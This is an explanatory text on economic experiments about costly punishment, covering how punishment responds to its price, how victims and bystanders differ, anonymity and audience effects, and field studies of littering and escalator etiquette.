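Ann removes 3 fewer tokens, which is 22 percent of her midpoint of 13.5, and dividing that by the 40 percent change in price gives about 0.56. Economists call her demand inelastic because it changes by a smaller percentage than the price. Dan's demand is elastic. Ann spends more on punishment after the price rise but does less damage, so an experimenter who recorded only spending might think she had become keener to punish.

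### Two ways to change the price

The price of punishment in Ann's usual game is one third. An experimenter can raise it to one half by making each point cost Ann more or take less from Dan.

| Version | Ann pays per point | Dan loses per point | Ann's cost for five points | Dan's loss from five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual game | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Higher cost | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Less harm | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

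Raising Ann's cost tests how much she is willing to pay. Reducing the harm each point does to Dan also tests this, but it weakens the penalty. Free riding gains Dan 12 tokens, so five points cost him more than he gains in the first two versions but not in the third. If he knows this, he has less reason to contribute in the third version, and Ann will soon face more free riding than before. The amount of punishment then depends on deterrence as well as price.

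A higher price can also weaken deterrence if Dan knows about it and expects Ann to punish less. The cleanest design therefore hides each punisher's price from everyone else.

### Changing what the punisher pays

Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, varied the price of punishment in an experiment with 216 participants at the University of Rhode Island and Brown University. Groups of three played a public goods game with 10 experimental dollars each, and nobody met the same person twice in the five rounds. Players learned their own price for taking a dollar from another player only after everyone had contributed, and this price changed at random from round to round. One set of participants faced prices from 0 to 120 cents, another from 0 to 30 cents, and a third from 30 to 70 cents.

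Players punished less as the price rose. They took an average of just over $3 from each other group member when punishment was free, $1.95 when each dollar removed cost 5 cents, $0.49 at 60 cents and $0.38 at 120 cents. These averages mix different offences, but Anderson and Putterman also estimated the response to a fixed offence. Someone who had contributed $2 less than the average of the other two could expect to lose $0.40 at a price of 40 cents and $0.20 at 90 cents, a price elasticity of about −0.9.

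When punishment was free, players took nothing in 44 percent of decisions. Under the simple spite formula, a player who put any value on other people's losses should have taken everything the target had earned, about $15 on average. Players also took more from free riders than from others, even though sparing people saved them no money.

Of the 72 players who faced the highest price, 120 cents, 14 paid it at least once. The 72 players punished in 23 of their 144 decisions, and in 17 of those the target had contributed no more than the punisher. Each of these 17 fines left the punisher further behind the target, so a wish for equal earnings cannot explain them.

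### Changing how much a point hurts

Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, kept the cost of a punishment point at 1 token and varied the punished player's loss from 1 to 4 tokens. Their 120 participants at Royal Holloway played in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, with the same endowment and return as in Ann's game. Groups that could not punish contributed an average of 4.7 tokens. Each row below covers six groups.

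| Harm per point | Price | Points bought | Tokens removed | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 256 | 512 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 202 | 606 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 102 | 408 | 17.0 |

The number of tokens players removed doubled as the price of removing a token fell from 1 to one third. Players bought fewer punishment points, but each point removed more tokens. At a price of one quarter, the number removed fell, which appears to break the law of demand.

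This is likely because players had less left to punish. Contributions did not differ significantly between the versions in the first round, but then rose where punishment was strong and fell where it was weak. In the last two rounds, 75 percent of players contributed everything when a punishment point removed 4 tokens, compared with 15 percent when it removed 1.

When Nikiforakis and Normann controlled for how far each target had fallen short, the estimated damage still rose only until each point took away about 3 tokens. This could mean that people have a suitable penalty in mind and stop once they reach it. However, the fitted curve is a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere, so a small drop at the end is weak evidence. Another problem is that the groups were fixed, so even a player with no wish to hurt anyone might use more points when each one does more harm, because each would do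 more to change a free rider's future behaviour.

Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, charged participants either 1 or 3 tokens for each unit of punishment, which removed either 1 or 3 tokens from the person punished. The four combinations give prices of one third, 1, 1 and 3 tokens per token removed. Participants played six rounds in groups of three and never met the same person twice. According to Bond (2019), in *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, these participants were more representative of the population than the usual students.

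Egas and Riedl found that how much people punished depended strongly on the ratio of cost to harm. Cooperation held up only when punishment cost the punisher 1 token and took 3 from the target, not when both lost 3 or both lost 1. They attribute the effect on cooperation to how much people could free ride before anyone punished them.

The cost of punishing and the harm to the person punished may matter less to a group's earnings than other rules of the game. Alsobay and colleagues varied cost and harm separately, and neither was among the six features that best predicted how punishment affected earnings.

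### When everyone knows the price in advance

*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) defines the price as what a punisher pays to remove one token. The experiment varied this price by changing how much each token spent would remove. Seventy-two Middlebury College students played 15 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each player could see and fine only one other member, who could not fine that player back. This removed the temptation to leave the punishing to others. The price was 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for three rounds each, rising in half the sessions and falling in the rest.

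Participants knew the order of the prices, and their contributions responded. Contributions fell steadily when the price was rising, but when it was falling they dropped at first and then recovered as punishment became cheaper. The behaviour being punished therefore changed along with the price, and Carpenter's first estimate of the price elasticity, −1.22, reflects both changes. The estimate was −0.79 after controlling for what the punisher and the target had contributed, among other things, so a 10 percent rise in price would reduce punishment by about 8 percent.

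This is close to the −0.9 implied by Anderson and Putterman's estimates, although the two experiments used different price ranges and varied the price in different ways. Players in Carpenter's experiment kept buying fines even though the fines had no detectable effect on what their targets contributed next. That behavior fits a taste for punishing better than a plan to reform free riders.

### What falling demand leaves open

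People punish less when the price of punishing rises, which shows that they weigh punishment against money. This is evidence against the idea that anger makes them punish regardless of cost, and against pure carelessness, because someone pressing keys at random would not respond to the price. These conclusions assume that the player cares about the money, which is uncertain for a language model playing with made-up tokens.

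People with different motives for punishing can all punish less when it costs more, so their response to price does not reveal why they punish. An avenger who enjoys the target's loss will buy less of it as the price rises. So will someone who thinks free riders deserve a fine but has other uses for her tokens. Spiteful people and people who resent generosity face the same trade-off.

Even the shape of the average curve can be misleading, because average demand can fall gradually when each player punishes either as much as possible or not at all. Suppose three spiteful players value each token of someone else's loss at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 tokens. Under the spite formula, each player takes as much as possible when the price is below that value and nothing when it is above. All three punish at a price of 0.1, two at 0.3, one at 0.6 and none at 0.9, so their average demand falls step by step.

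### Demand for punishing free riders and cooperators

A more revealing experiment would measure two demand curves for each player, one for fining free riders and one for fining cooperators. A purely spiteful player should have the same curve for both. A player who only enforces a norm of contributing should pay to fine free riders but never fine cooperators, even when doing so is free. A player who resents generosity should pay more to fine cooperators than to fine free riders.

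The single-round Zurich experiment by Falk and colleagues compared only two prices, and different people faced each. Cooperators' demand for punishing defectors had an elasticity of only about −0.2, counting both how many punished and how much they took. Cooperators rarely punished one another at either price, so the target's behaviour mattered much more to them than the price. Defectors' demand was far more elastic and was nearly the same whether the target was a cooperator or a defector, so they do not appear to have been enforcing cooperation.

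It would be convenient if antisocial punishers always gave up when the price rose, since a higher price would then remove the harmful punishment and keep the useful kind. Carpenter's estimates do not support this:

| Punisher and usual target | Share of players | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors who punish free riders | 30.6% | −0.34 |
| Free riders who punish free riders | 31.9% | −1.03 |
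| Free riders who punish cooperators | 5.6% | −0.03 |

The estimate of −0.03 is very weak evidence that people who punished cooperators almost completely ignored the price. It comes from four players, who punished 12 times in the 56 decisions used, and their response to price did not differ significantly from that of free riders who punished other free riders. Carpenter suggests that the four players may have wanted to express contempt for people who contributed.

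Anderson and Putterman have more data, but no separate demand curves for the two kinds of target. They sorted participants into three types. About 31 percent hardly ever punished, and 47 percent punished mainly free riders. The remaining 22 percent punished heavily, and when punishing cost them anything, they did so without much regard to what the target had contributed.

Their estimates imply that raising the price from 30 to 60 cents would halve what the second type took from someone $2 below average, from about $0.67 to $0.34, but would reduce what the indiscriminate punishers took only from $1.85 to $1.52. The elasticities are about −1.0 and −0.3, so in this experiment the indiscriminate punishers were less sensitive to price. They did respond to it, however, so they were probably not simply confused.

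The targets also stayed much the same. The highest contributor in a group, or someone tied for highest, received about 24 percent of fines when punishment was free and 23 percent when it was not. If demand for punishing cooperators were much more elastic than demand for punishing others, that share should have clearly fallen. This check is crude because it is based on the number of fines, not their size, and because everybody in a group of equal contributors is tied for highest. Still, in 6 of the 23 cases in which someone paid 120 cents to remove a dollar, the target had contributed more than the punisher.

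These results are hard to reconcile with Zurich, where no defector paid even the equal price to harm a cooperator. Six decisions could be mistakes or the work of a few unusual people. The studies also grouped players differently, Falk and colleagues by whether they had cooperated and Anderson and Putterman by how they punished, so an indiscriminate punisher in Rhode Island may well have contributed a lot. A study that asked players in advance about every kind of target, as Falk and colleagues did, and used Anderson and Putterman's private prices would show whether the same person stops punishing cooperators at a lower price than free riders.

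## Victims and bystanders punishing the same act

A victim may fine someone to take revenge, to enforce a rule, or both, so experimenters compare victims with bystanders. If bystanders pay as much to punish the same act, victims may mostly be enforcing a rule too, but if they pay much less, the personal loss probably matters. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *Third-party punishment and social norms*, made this comparison in four experiments with students in Zurich.

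### Bystanders in Zurich

The first experiment used a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, had 100 points and could give up to half to a recipient who had no say. A bystander with 50 points could pay to punish the dictator, at the same price as in Ann's game, and stated in advance how much to spend for each possible division.

Almost two thirds of the 22 bystanders punished unfair divisions. A dictator who gave nothing lost an average of 42 points, and the loss fell by about 8.4 points for every 10 points given. Keeping an extra 10 points therefore still earned the dictator about 1.6 points. Equal divisions drew almost no punishment.

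In the second experiment, 24 bystanders watched a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players could keep 10 points or send them to the other, who then received 30. When one player cooperated and the other defected, 46 percent of bystanders punished the defector. When both defected, only 21 percent punished them, and the fines were much smaller. Bystanders apparently objected more to exploiting a cooperator than to defection itself. Only one bystander fined players who had both cooperated, and only two fined a cooperator whose partner had defected.

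### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of victims and bystanders should have both respond to the same act, with the same information, the same price for punishing and the same amount of money to spend. Simply comparing bystanders in one study with victims in another doesn't ensure this.

Fehr and Fischbacher came close to this comparison by having people play both victim and bystander. In a dictator game with 92 students, recipients could fine their own dictator in one condition and another pair's dictator in the other. They had 50 points for punishment in each condition. No two recipients could punish each other's dictators, which prevented them from trading favours. People punished less as bystanders if they had already played the victim, so the main comparison uses only the role each person played first.

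For every 10 points by which a transfer fell short of half, victims took 13.6 points from the dictator and bystanders took 6.2. Dictators earned the most by giving half when they faced a victim, but by giving only 10 points when they faced a single bystander.

The last experiment made the same comparison in the prisoner's dilemma, with 94 students:

| Who could punish | Punished a defector | Average taken from a defector | Punished a cooperator | Average taken from a cooperator |
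|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own partner | 67% | 25.2 | 8% | 2.0 |
| A bystander, if the target's partner had cooperated | 59% | 9.3 | 15% | 1.8 |
| A bystander, if the target's partner had defected | 33% | 4.3 | 15% | 2.1 |

Nearly as many bystanders as partners punished someone who had exploited a cooperator, but their fines were much smaller. Partners who punished took about 38 points on average, while bystanders who punished took about 16. Defecting gained a player 10 points, so it was profitable on average in front of a bystander but not against a partner who could punish. Six of the 48 partners had defected themselves and were not really victims, but the gap remains among punishers who had cooperated. Seven of 46 bystanders punished cooperators, compared with 4 of 48 partners, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

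The gap between how much victims and bystanders punish is a problem for Levine's character-based formula. A stingy transfer gives everyone the same information about the dictator's character, so the formula predicts that victims and bystanders will punish it equally.

Inequity aversion explains the results better. If a dictator keeps another 10 points, the dictator's lead over the victim grows by 20, because the victim loses what the dictator gains, while the lead over a bystander grows by only 10. People who punished just to close the gap would therefore increase their fines twice as fast when they were victims as when they were bystanders, and the observed ratio is about 2.2.

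Two other results count against this explanation. Bystanders whose own dictator had been generous had less reason to envy the other dictator, but they did not punish significantly less. In the second experiment, players finished 15 points behind the bystander when both defected and 5 points ahead when both cooperated. Five bystanders fined the defectors and one fined the cooperators, the opposite of what envy predicts, although these numbers are tiny.

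A fair comparison should also give the bystander no reason to envy the dictator, but this conflicts with giving both punishers the same amount of money. An unfair dictator ends up richer than the victim, and usually richer than a bystander who has as much as the victim. A bystander rich enough not to envy the dictator has more than the victim to spend on fines. Experimenters therefore have to vary the bystander's money separately and see whether punishment changes.

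### Anger, indignation and favours between groups

In *Norm Enforcement*, Carpenter and Matthews (2012) borrowed the social theorist Jon Elster's distinction between anger, which people feel when someone harms their interests, and indignation, which they feel when someone violates a norm. Carpenter and Matthews expected anger to drive punishment by victims and indignation to drive punishment by bystanders. They also considered group reciprocity, in which members of one group punish free riders in another group and expect the same service in return.

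In an experiment at Middlebury College, 200 students played a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. Two groups played side by side, and free riding in one did not affect earnings in the other. Each student was therefore a possible victim of free riding in their own group and a bystander to the other. Each token spent on punishment took two tokens from the person punished. The table shows the share of students who punished at all, among those who had the chance.

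| Who could punish the other group | Punished someone in their own group | Punished someone in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | – |
| One group only | 33% | 10% |
| Both groups at the same time | 30% | 30% |
| Both groups, one after the other | 43% | 38% |

The 10 percent figure best isolates indignation because the other group could not reciprocate, but it is a rough estimate based on two of 20 students. Carpenter and Matthews attribute the higher figures in the last two rows to group reciprocity.

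Students mostly fined outsiders who had contributed little, which counts against another possible explanation, retaliation. In those versions the outsiders could also fine the student's own group, but a student who wanted to get even would more likely have fined high contributors, since they are usually the ones suspected of fining free riders.

Victims and bystanders also seemed to punish different things. Within their own group, students fined people who had contributed less than average and, to a lesser extent, people who had contributed more. They fined outsiders almost only for contributing too little. Carpenter and Matthews conclude that victims use punishment to promote conformity, while bystanders use it to promote contributions. The data support the conclusion about bystanders more directly, because rivalry or spite within the group, as well as conformity, would produce fines against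 above-average contributors.

The standard bystanders use to judge a contribution too small is less clear. Carpenter and Matthews found similar results whether they compared the target's contribution with the average in the target's group, with what the punisher had expected, or with what the punisher had contributed.

Čellárová and Stäbler (2024), in *Social Norm Perceptions in Third-Party Punishment*, asked participants before and after an online dictator game what a dictator should give, what other people considered appropriate, and what dictators usually gave. Participants punished more if they personally favoured larger transfers or believed that larger transfers were typical. When either of these views was held constant, participants who thought that other people had high standards punished less. Bystanders therefore seem to enforce their own standard, or what they believe is typical,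 more than what they think society approves of. This weakens the common assumption that bystander punishment reveals a shared norm.

### Bystanders in small societies

Most of these participants were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists ran two games with 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents. One was a dictator game with a bystander. The populations included Hadza foragers in Tanzania, Tsimane forager-farmers in Bolivia, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, and workers in Accra, Ghana.

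Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, found that people in every population were willing to pay to punish as behaviour became more unequal, though how much they punished varied widely. Carpenter and Matthews note that punishment was more common in populations that behaved more altruistically.

Community size seems to explain some of the variation. In *More 'altruistic' punishment in larger societies*, Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues (2008) compared populations by the size of their local groups and found more bystander punishment in larger, more complex societies. People in a small group know one another's reputations and can easily avoid a cheat, but people in a large population often deal with strangers, so punishment by bystanders could replace reputation. Henrich's team also found more punishment in larger communities in a second round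 of games, conducted in 15 populations and published in 2010.

This is a correlation across about 15 populations, and larger communities also differ in their markets, courts and religions. The games also left a selfish dictator richer than the bystander, a weakness that *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment* (Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand, 2015) points out in most experiments of this kind. Some populations may therefore have punished more because they were more envious, or because they were more willing to do what seemed to be expected of them in the game.

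Punishment by bystanders begins early in life. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, which found similarities in how such punishment develops and how social norms influence it.

### Envy and the invitation to punish

Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013) argue in *Do humans really punish altruistically?* that the standard game exaggerates how much bystanders punish. Mistakes and a wish to take part can only show up as punishment, as in the ordinary public goods game. The victim learns about the fine, so the bystander may be trying to impress an audience. Bystanders state their fines in advance for a series of more and less unfair divisions, which suggests to them that their answers should vary and requires them to predict how angry they would be. Questionnaires about anger may also measure envy of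 the dictator's gains.

Pedersen and colleagues told students at the University of Miami that they were playing with two other people, but a computer made the other players' choices. Everyone started with $5, and one player, the dictator, took either $4 or nothing from the recipient. The student was either the recipient or a witness. In the next round, the student and the dictator each got another $5, and no third player watched. The student could give the dictator money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for each dollar taken away from the dictator.

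| After the dictator took $4 | Victims | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Took any money from the dictator | 21 of 61 | 11 of 65 |
| Took at least $4 | 13 of 61 | 2 of 65 |

Few witnesses fined the dictator at least $4, the amount needed to cancel the gain from stealing. Victims reported more anger than students whom the dictator had treated fairly. Witnesses of unfair treatment reported more envy than witnesses of fair treatment, but not more anger.

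The comparison between victims and witnesses is slightly confounded. Students did not know how many rounds there would be, so victims may have punished partly to stop the dictator from taking from them again. Pedersen and colleagues also changed several features at once, and they acknowledge that they cannot say which one reduced punishment by witnesses.

It is doubtful that envy itself explains the witnesses' punishment. Another 45 witnesses started the first round with $9, as much as the unfair dictator ended up with. They felt less envy than the witnesses with $5 but did not punish significantly less, although the witnesses with $5 punished little to begin with.

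The evidence that people mispredict how much they would punish is also mixed. Among real witnesses, 3 percent (2 of 65) took at least $4. Among people recruited online who imagined being a witness, 16 percent said they would. But among Miami students who imagined it, the figure was 6 percent (5 of 85), which is hard to distinguish from the rate among real witnesses. Both groups who imagined it predicted more anger than real witnesses reported.

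Jordan and colleagues tested envy and prediction errors separately. In their first online experiment, dictators had 50 cents and gave the recipient either half or nothing. Bystanders had either 25 or 50 cents, and either responded to an actual choice or stated their fines in advance. Bystanders with 25 cents spent an average of about 2.3 cents on punishing a selfish dictator, and those with 50 cents spent about 1.8. The difference is not significant, but a modest effect of envy remains possible. Stating fines in advance made no significant difference either.

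In a second experiment, bystanders who had half as much as the dictator spent 2.7 cents punishing a dictator who gave nothing. Those who had as much as the dictator spent 3.7 cents when both had a dollar and 3.5 cents when both had 50 cents. If envy were the main motive, the poorer bystanders should have spent more. In both experiments, people who were angrier punished more, but those who were more envious did not.

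Jordan and colleagues make a good case against envy as the explanation for bystanders' punishment, at least for stakes of a few cents. They do not answer the complaint that the game invites punishment, because punishing was still the only action available to their bystanders. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment by Almenberg and others in which bystanders could reward as well as punish, and there was still a small amount of punishment when dictators gave nothing.

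How often bystanders punish may depend heavily on whether the experiment prompts them to. About 60 percent punished unfair dictators in Zurich, where punishing was the only action available to them. The figure was 17 percent in Miami, where they could also give money, and 10 percent in Middlebury's one-way version, where they had their own game to play. These experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that a sizeable minority of people will punish on a stranger's behalf without much prompting, and that the Zurich figure overestimates how many would.

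Even angry bystanders may serve their own interests when they punish. Krasnow (2016) questions the view that third-party punishment evolved to benefit the group, and proposes that it deters people from mistreating the punisher.

### Bystanders who can punish one another

If a single bystander punishes too weakly to deter anyone, several together might succeed. But each may leave the punishing to the others, which would make them second-order free riders like Ben and Cleo. In *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025) tested whether bystanders do this, and whether letting them punish one another prevents it.

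The 516 participants were students in Newcastle in the United Kingdom and Sonipat in India. Two players in each group played a prisoner's dilemma once, in which exploiting a cooperator earned 88 points instead of the 72 from mutual cooperation. One version had one bystander who could punish the players, and another had three. In a third version, three bystanders could also punish one another after seeing how each had punished the players. Punishers always gave up one third of a point for each point they removed.

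In Newcastle, bystanders punished defectors less often and less heavily when two other bystanders were present, but three bystanders together still took more from a defector than one did alone. When bystanders could punish one another, they fined those who had not punished defectors and those who had punished cooperators. This encouraged bystanders to punish defectors.

In Newcastle, only the bystanders took part in the extra stage, so defectors could not retaliate, unlike the free riders at Royal Holloway and in Rennes.

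Kamei and colleagues calculate that the expected fines in Newcastle made it more profitable to cooperate with a partner who cooperated. Yet the players did not cooperate more. The cooperation rate was 67 percent with one bystander, 81 percent with three, and 63 percent with three who could punish one another, but these differences are not significant. With only 38 players in the last version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The players also made just one decision, so they could not learn from being punished.

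In Sonipat, bystanders punished less overall, and the presence of others made no clear difference. They fined one another for failing to punish defectors, but not especially for punishing cooperators. Defecting remained more profitable whatever the other player did.

Kamei and colleagues chose the two countries because extended family ties have historically been tighter in India, and earlier research links tight kinship to weaker norms of punishing on behalf of strangers. The results are compatible with that idea but provide little support for it, because the experiment covered only one university in each country. The Indian university, in Sonipat, charges far higher fees than most in the country and draws many of its students from wealthy families.

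## Punishment without an audience and outside the laboratory

Bystanders who pay to punish a stranger may want a good reputation as well as justice. If they wanted only the reputation, they would not punish when nobody could find out. Some experimenters have therefore designed studies in which even they cannot tell who punished. Others have left the laboratory and broken rules in public to see whether strangers object, even though objecting risks an argument or worse.

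### When not even the experimenter knows

A punisher can be anonymous to the target, to the other players or to the experimenter. Punishers whom the target can't identify don't have to fear retaliation, but they also can't frighten the target into treating them better. If the other players can't identify them either, punishing doesn't change their standing in the group. Most of the bystanders described so far had both kinds of anonymity, but the experimenters still recorded what each of them did and paid them accordingly.

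Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien (2007), in *Audience effects on moralistic punishment*, removed this last observer too. They showed 87 students at the University of Pennsylvania the record of a real prisoner's dilemma in which one player had cooperated and the other had then defected. The defector earned $30 and the cooperator nothing, whereas each would have earned $25 if they had both cooperated. Each student received $10 and could spend any part of it to deduct three times that amount from the defector's earnings.

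In the anonymous condition, students sealed the money they wanted to spend in one envelope and dropped it into a closed bin on their way out, so nobody could tell whose it was. In the second condition, they knew they would have to count out the money with an experimenter. In the third, they expected to stand up and announce the amount to everyone in the session, about 15 students and two experimenters.

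| Who would know | Students who punished | Average spent | Average taken from the defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 | $3.18 |
| One experimenter | 65% | $2.54 | $7.62 |
| Everyone in the session | 67% | $3.17 | $9.51 |

The defector had gained $5 by defecting, so the average punishment made defection unprofitable only when somebody was watching. Most of the increase in punishment came with the first observer, and the difference between one observer and a roomful was not significant. Ordinary experiments, in which the researchers can see who did what, may therefore overstate how much bystanders would punish in secret. But counting out banknotes with an experimenter probably feels more like being watched than clicking on a screen does.

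An earlier experiment with 43 bystanders gave a less clear result. The offender had kept $39 and left $1 for a player who had trusted him or her. Nine of the 24 anonymous bystanders punished the offender, as did 9 of the 19 who knew the experimenter would see their choice. The difference between the two groups in the amount spent on punishment fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), though significantly more of the observed bystanders spent over half their money.

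Some people still punish when they are fully anonymous. In the larger experiment, their average spending on punishment was about a third of what students spent in front of the whole session, though that fraction is rough because each condition had only about 30 people. The remaining punishment could reflect a wish to see defectors punished, or it could be a habit. People who usually have a reputation to protect may still react with indignation on the rare occasions when nobody is looking. *Signaling when no one is watching* supports the habit explanation with anonymous experiments on 8,440 people, who reported more outrage at someone else's selfishness when they had no chance to show their own generosity by sharing money.

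Victims may care less about being watched than bystanders do. Kurzban and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick that used a version of the ultimatum game. Players rejected uneven splits about as often when their decisions were hidden from the experimenter. The comparison is only suggestive because the two games are quite different, but it fits the evidence that victims have a personal reason to punish that bystanders lack.

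### What punishers gain from being seen

Kurzban and colleagues did not test whether people who punish deserve a better reputation. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, argue that punishing can be good evidence of character if trustworthy people lose less by punishing than exploitative people do. They might lose less because they attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation. Whatever makes honest dealing profitable for them, such as grateful partners or leaders who reward cooperation, may also reward them for protecting others.

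Suppose that half of 100 people are trustworthy and half are exploitative. A trustworthy partner earns you $1 and an exploitative one costs you $2, so picking a partner at random loses you 50 cents on average. Suppose also that punishing is easy enough to be worthwhile for 40 percent of the trustworthy people and 10 percent of the exploitative ones. That makes 20 trustworthy punishers and 5 exploitative ones. Picking a punisher gains you (20 × 1 − 5 × 2)/25 = $0.40 on average, while picking someone who did not punish loses you $0.80. You would therefore accept only punishers as partners, which gives people a reason to punish even if punishment deters nobody.

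In general, picking punishers pays if

(trustworthy people's rate of punishing ÷ exploitative people's rate) > (expected loss from exploitative partners ÷ expected gain from trustworthy ones).

In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.

Punishing becomes less useful as a signal when people can also show their character by helping. Someone who fines a selfish person but has just refused to help anyone does not look very trustworthy. The model therefore predicts that people will punish less when they can also help, and that others will give less weight to whether they punished.

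Jordan and colleagues tested this online. In the first stage, a bystander could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money. In the second, a new player, the chooser, learned what the bystander had done and decided how much money to send them. The experimenters tripled this money, and the bystander decided how much to give back. In one condition, the bystander could only punish. In another, the bystander could also share money with someone in a separate decision, and the chooser learned about that too. The last two columns give the differences between punishers and non-punishers in percentage points, adjusted for helping in the condition that allowed it.

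| What the bystander could do | Pairs | Bystanders who punished | Extra money sent to punishers | Extra money punishers gave back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 397 | 41% | 16 | 8 |
| Punish and help | 393 | 30% | 4 | −0.3 |

Punishers really were more trustworthy when the chooser could see only whether the bystander had punished. When the chooser also knew whether the bystander had helped, punishing did not further predict how much the bystander would give back. Helping predicted this much better. Choosers sent helpers 37 to 39 points more than people who had not helped, and helpers gave back 22 to 25 points more.

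The drop from 41 to 30 percent suggests that some people punish to look good and stop when they have a better way to do so. But bystanders in the second condition also had a chance to give money away, and some may have felt they had already done their share. Since the chooser always learned about the punishment, the experiment can't show how many people would have punished in secret. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) made that comparison in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, but with language-model agents.

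### What the audience approves of

An audience does not always encourage punishment. In *Social Influence on Third-Party Punishment*, Carbonara and Fabbri had bystanders choose their fines, told them what other bystanders had spent on average, and then had them choose again. The further this average was from what bystanders had expected, the more likely they were to change their fines. In one version, five other participants would see the new fines and vote to send a smiling or a sad face. Carbonara and Fabbri conclude that some people respond to the prospect of approval but not to the information alone.

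An audience that values cooperation can restrain people who would otherwise punish cooperators. In an experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, for example, players fined people who had a record of punishing high contributors.

Observers can also make punishing free riders seem unnecessary, because a free rider who has been seen has already lost face. *Social image concerns promote cooperation more than altruistic punishment* compared games with and without an observer. Participants spent an average of 57 percent of their available money on punishment when there was no observer and 44.7 percent when there was one (p = 0.039).

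Where people depend on a reputation for hitting back, onlookers may care more about toughness than fairness. If bystander punishment evolved as a deterrent, as Krasnow proposes, people may punish in an anonymous laboratory even though nobody there learns how tough they are. Jordan and colleagues found only slight signs of a reputation for toughness among their online participants. In a second experiment, choosers again sent punishers 16 points more when they stood to gain from finding a trustworthy partner. In an ultimatum game, where they stood to gain from making better offers to people who would reject bad ones, they offered punishers only 3 points more.

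The result might be different in places where people can't rely on the police and ignoring one insult leads to more. There, an audience could encourage Dan to retaliate when Ann fines him for free riding, and punishment would do less to support cooperation.

### Littering in front of strangers

In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged 300 violations of two rules in the main subway station in Athens. In some, an experimenter blocked the left side of an escalator, which passengers keep clear for people who want to walk. In the others, an experimenter dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor. The passengers did not know they were in an experiment. On the escalators, the experimenter ignored the first request to move, so only passengers who insisted counted as punishers.

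Passengers punished 35 of the 300 violations, or 11.7 percent. By contrast, 88.6 percent of the students who played the public goods game in Athens punished somebody. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the students had ten rounds and three possible targets in each, while a passenger had one chance to react to one person.

People told the researchers that littering bothered them more than a blocked escalator, yet passengers punished only 4 percent of the litterers and 19.3 percent of the people who blocked the escalator. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that fear explains this, because people thought litterers were more likely to retaliate. Another possible reason is that a passenger stuck on an escalator is a victim as well as a bystander. The researchers tried to minimise this by choosing short escalators, where the delay was about eight seconds. Most of the people who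 insisted on getting past said they simply disliked the behaviour.

Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach published a second experiment in 2014, set in the two busiest train stations in Cologne. NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment* describes how drama students threw coffee cups on the platform and other actors reprimanded them. The reprimanding actor then dropped books in front of a passenger who had seen the reprimand. Passengers were no more likely to help these punishers than someone who had merely dropped books, but they were much less likely to help someone who had littered. When no actor stepped in, passengers reprimanded women who littered nearly five times as often as men who did.

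This counts against the idea that punishers earn a good reputation, but it doesn't refute it. Picking up a stranger's books involves no trust, and a passenger who admired the punisher had no reason to look for a partner on a station platform. The result does suggest that people who confront litterers can't expect much immediate reward.

The same researchers returned to Cologne in 2015 to test whether people punish worse offences more, as they do in the laboratory. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016), actresses dropped either a coffee cup or a large bag of litter near each of 404 passengers standing alone. People surveyed in the stations considered the bag worse and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. Yet passengers confronted the actress in 14.9 percent of cases when she dropped a cup and 14.4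 percent when she dropped a bag. Their reprimands were not significantly harsher for the bag either.

Fear of retaliation seems to be an important reason people do not intervene. Among those who said the litter would bother them but they would not intervene, 54 percent gave this fear as the reason when the violation was the cup and 67 percent when it was the bag. A worse offence makes people angrier but also makes the offender seem more dangerous.

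Many passengers withheld help from the litterer, which was safer than confronting her. In half of the trials, the actress dropped books soon after littering. Only about 12 percent of passengers helped her, whereas 43 percent had helped someone who had not littered in the 2014 experiment. When passengers had the chance to withhold help, 9 percent confronted her, compared with 20 percent when they did not. The Psychologist reports that when Berger and Hevenstone replicated the Athens littering experiment, passers-by also grumbled more often than they confronted the offender.

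All of these experiments staged violations, so they can't show how often people confront someone who has behaved well.

### Two weeks of everyday offences

Strangers on a platform will probably never meet again, but most everyday offences involve people who know each other. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, asked 257 people in the Netherlands to report each day for two weeks on behaviour they considered immoral or improper. Participants confronted the offender in 35 percent of cases, gossiped in 44 percent and avoided the offender in 35 percent. When they were present and could have confronted the offender, they did so in 43 percent of cases.

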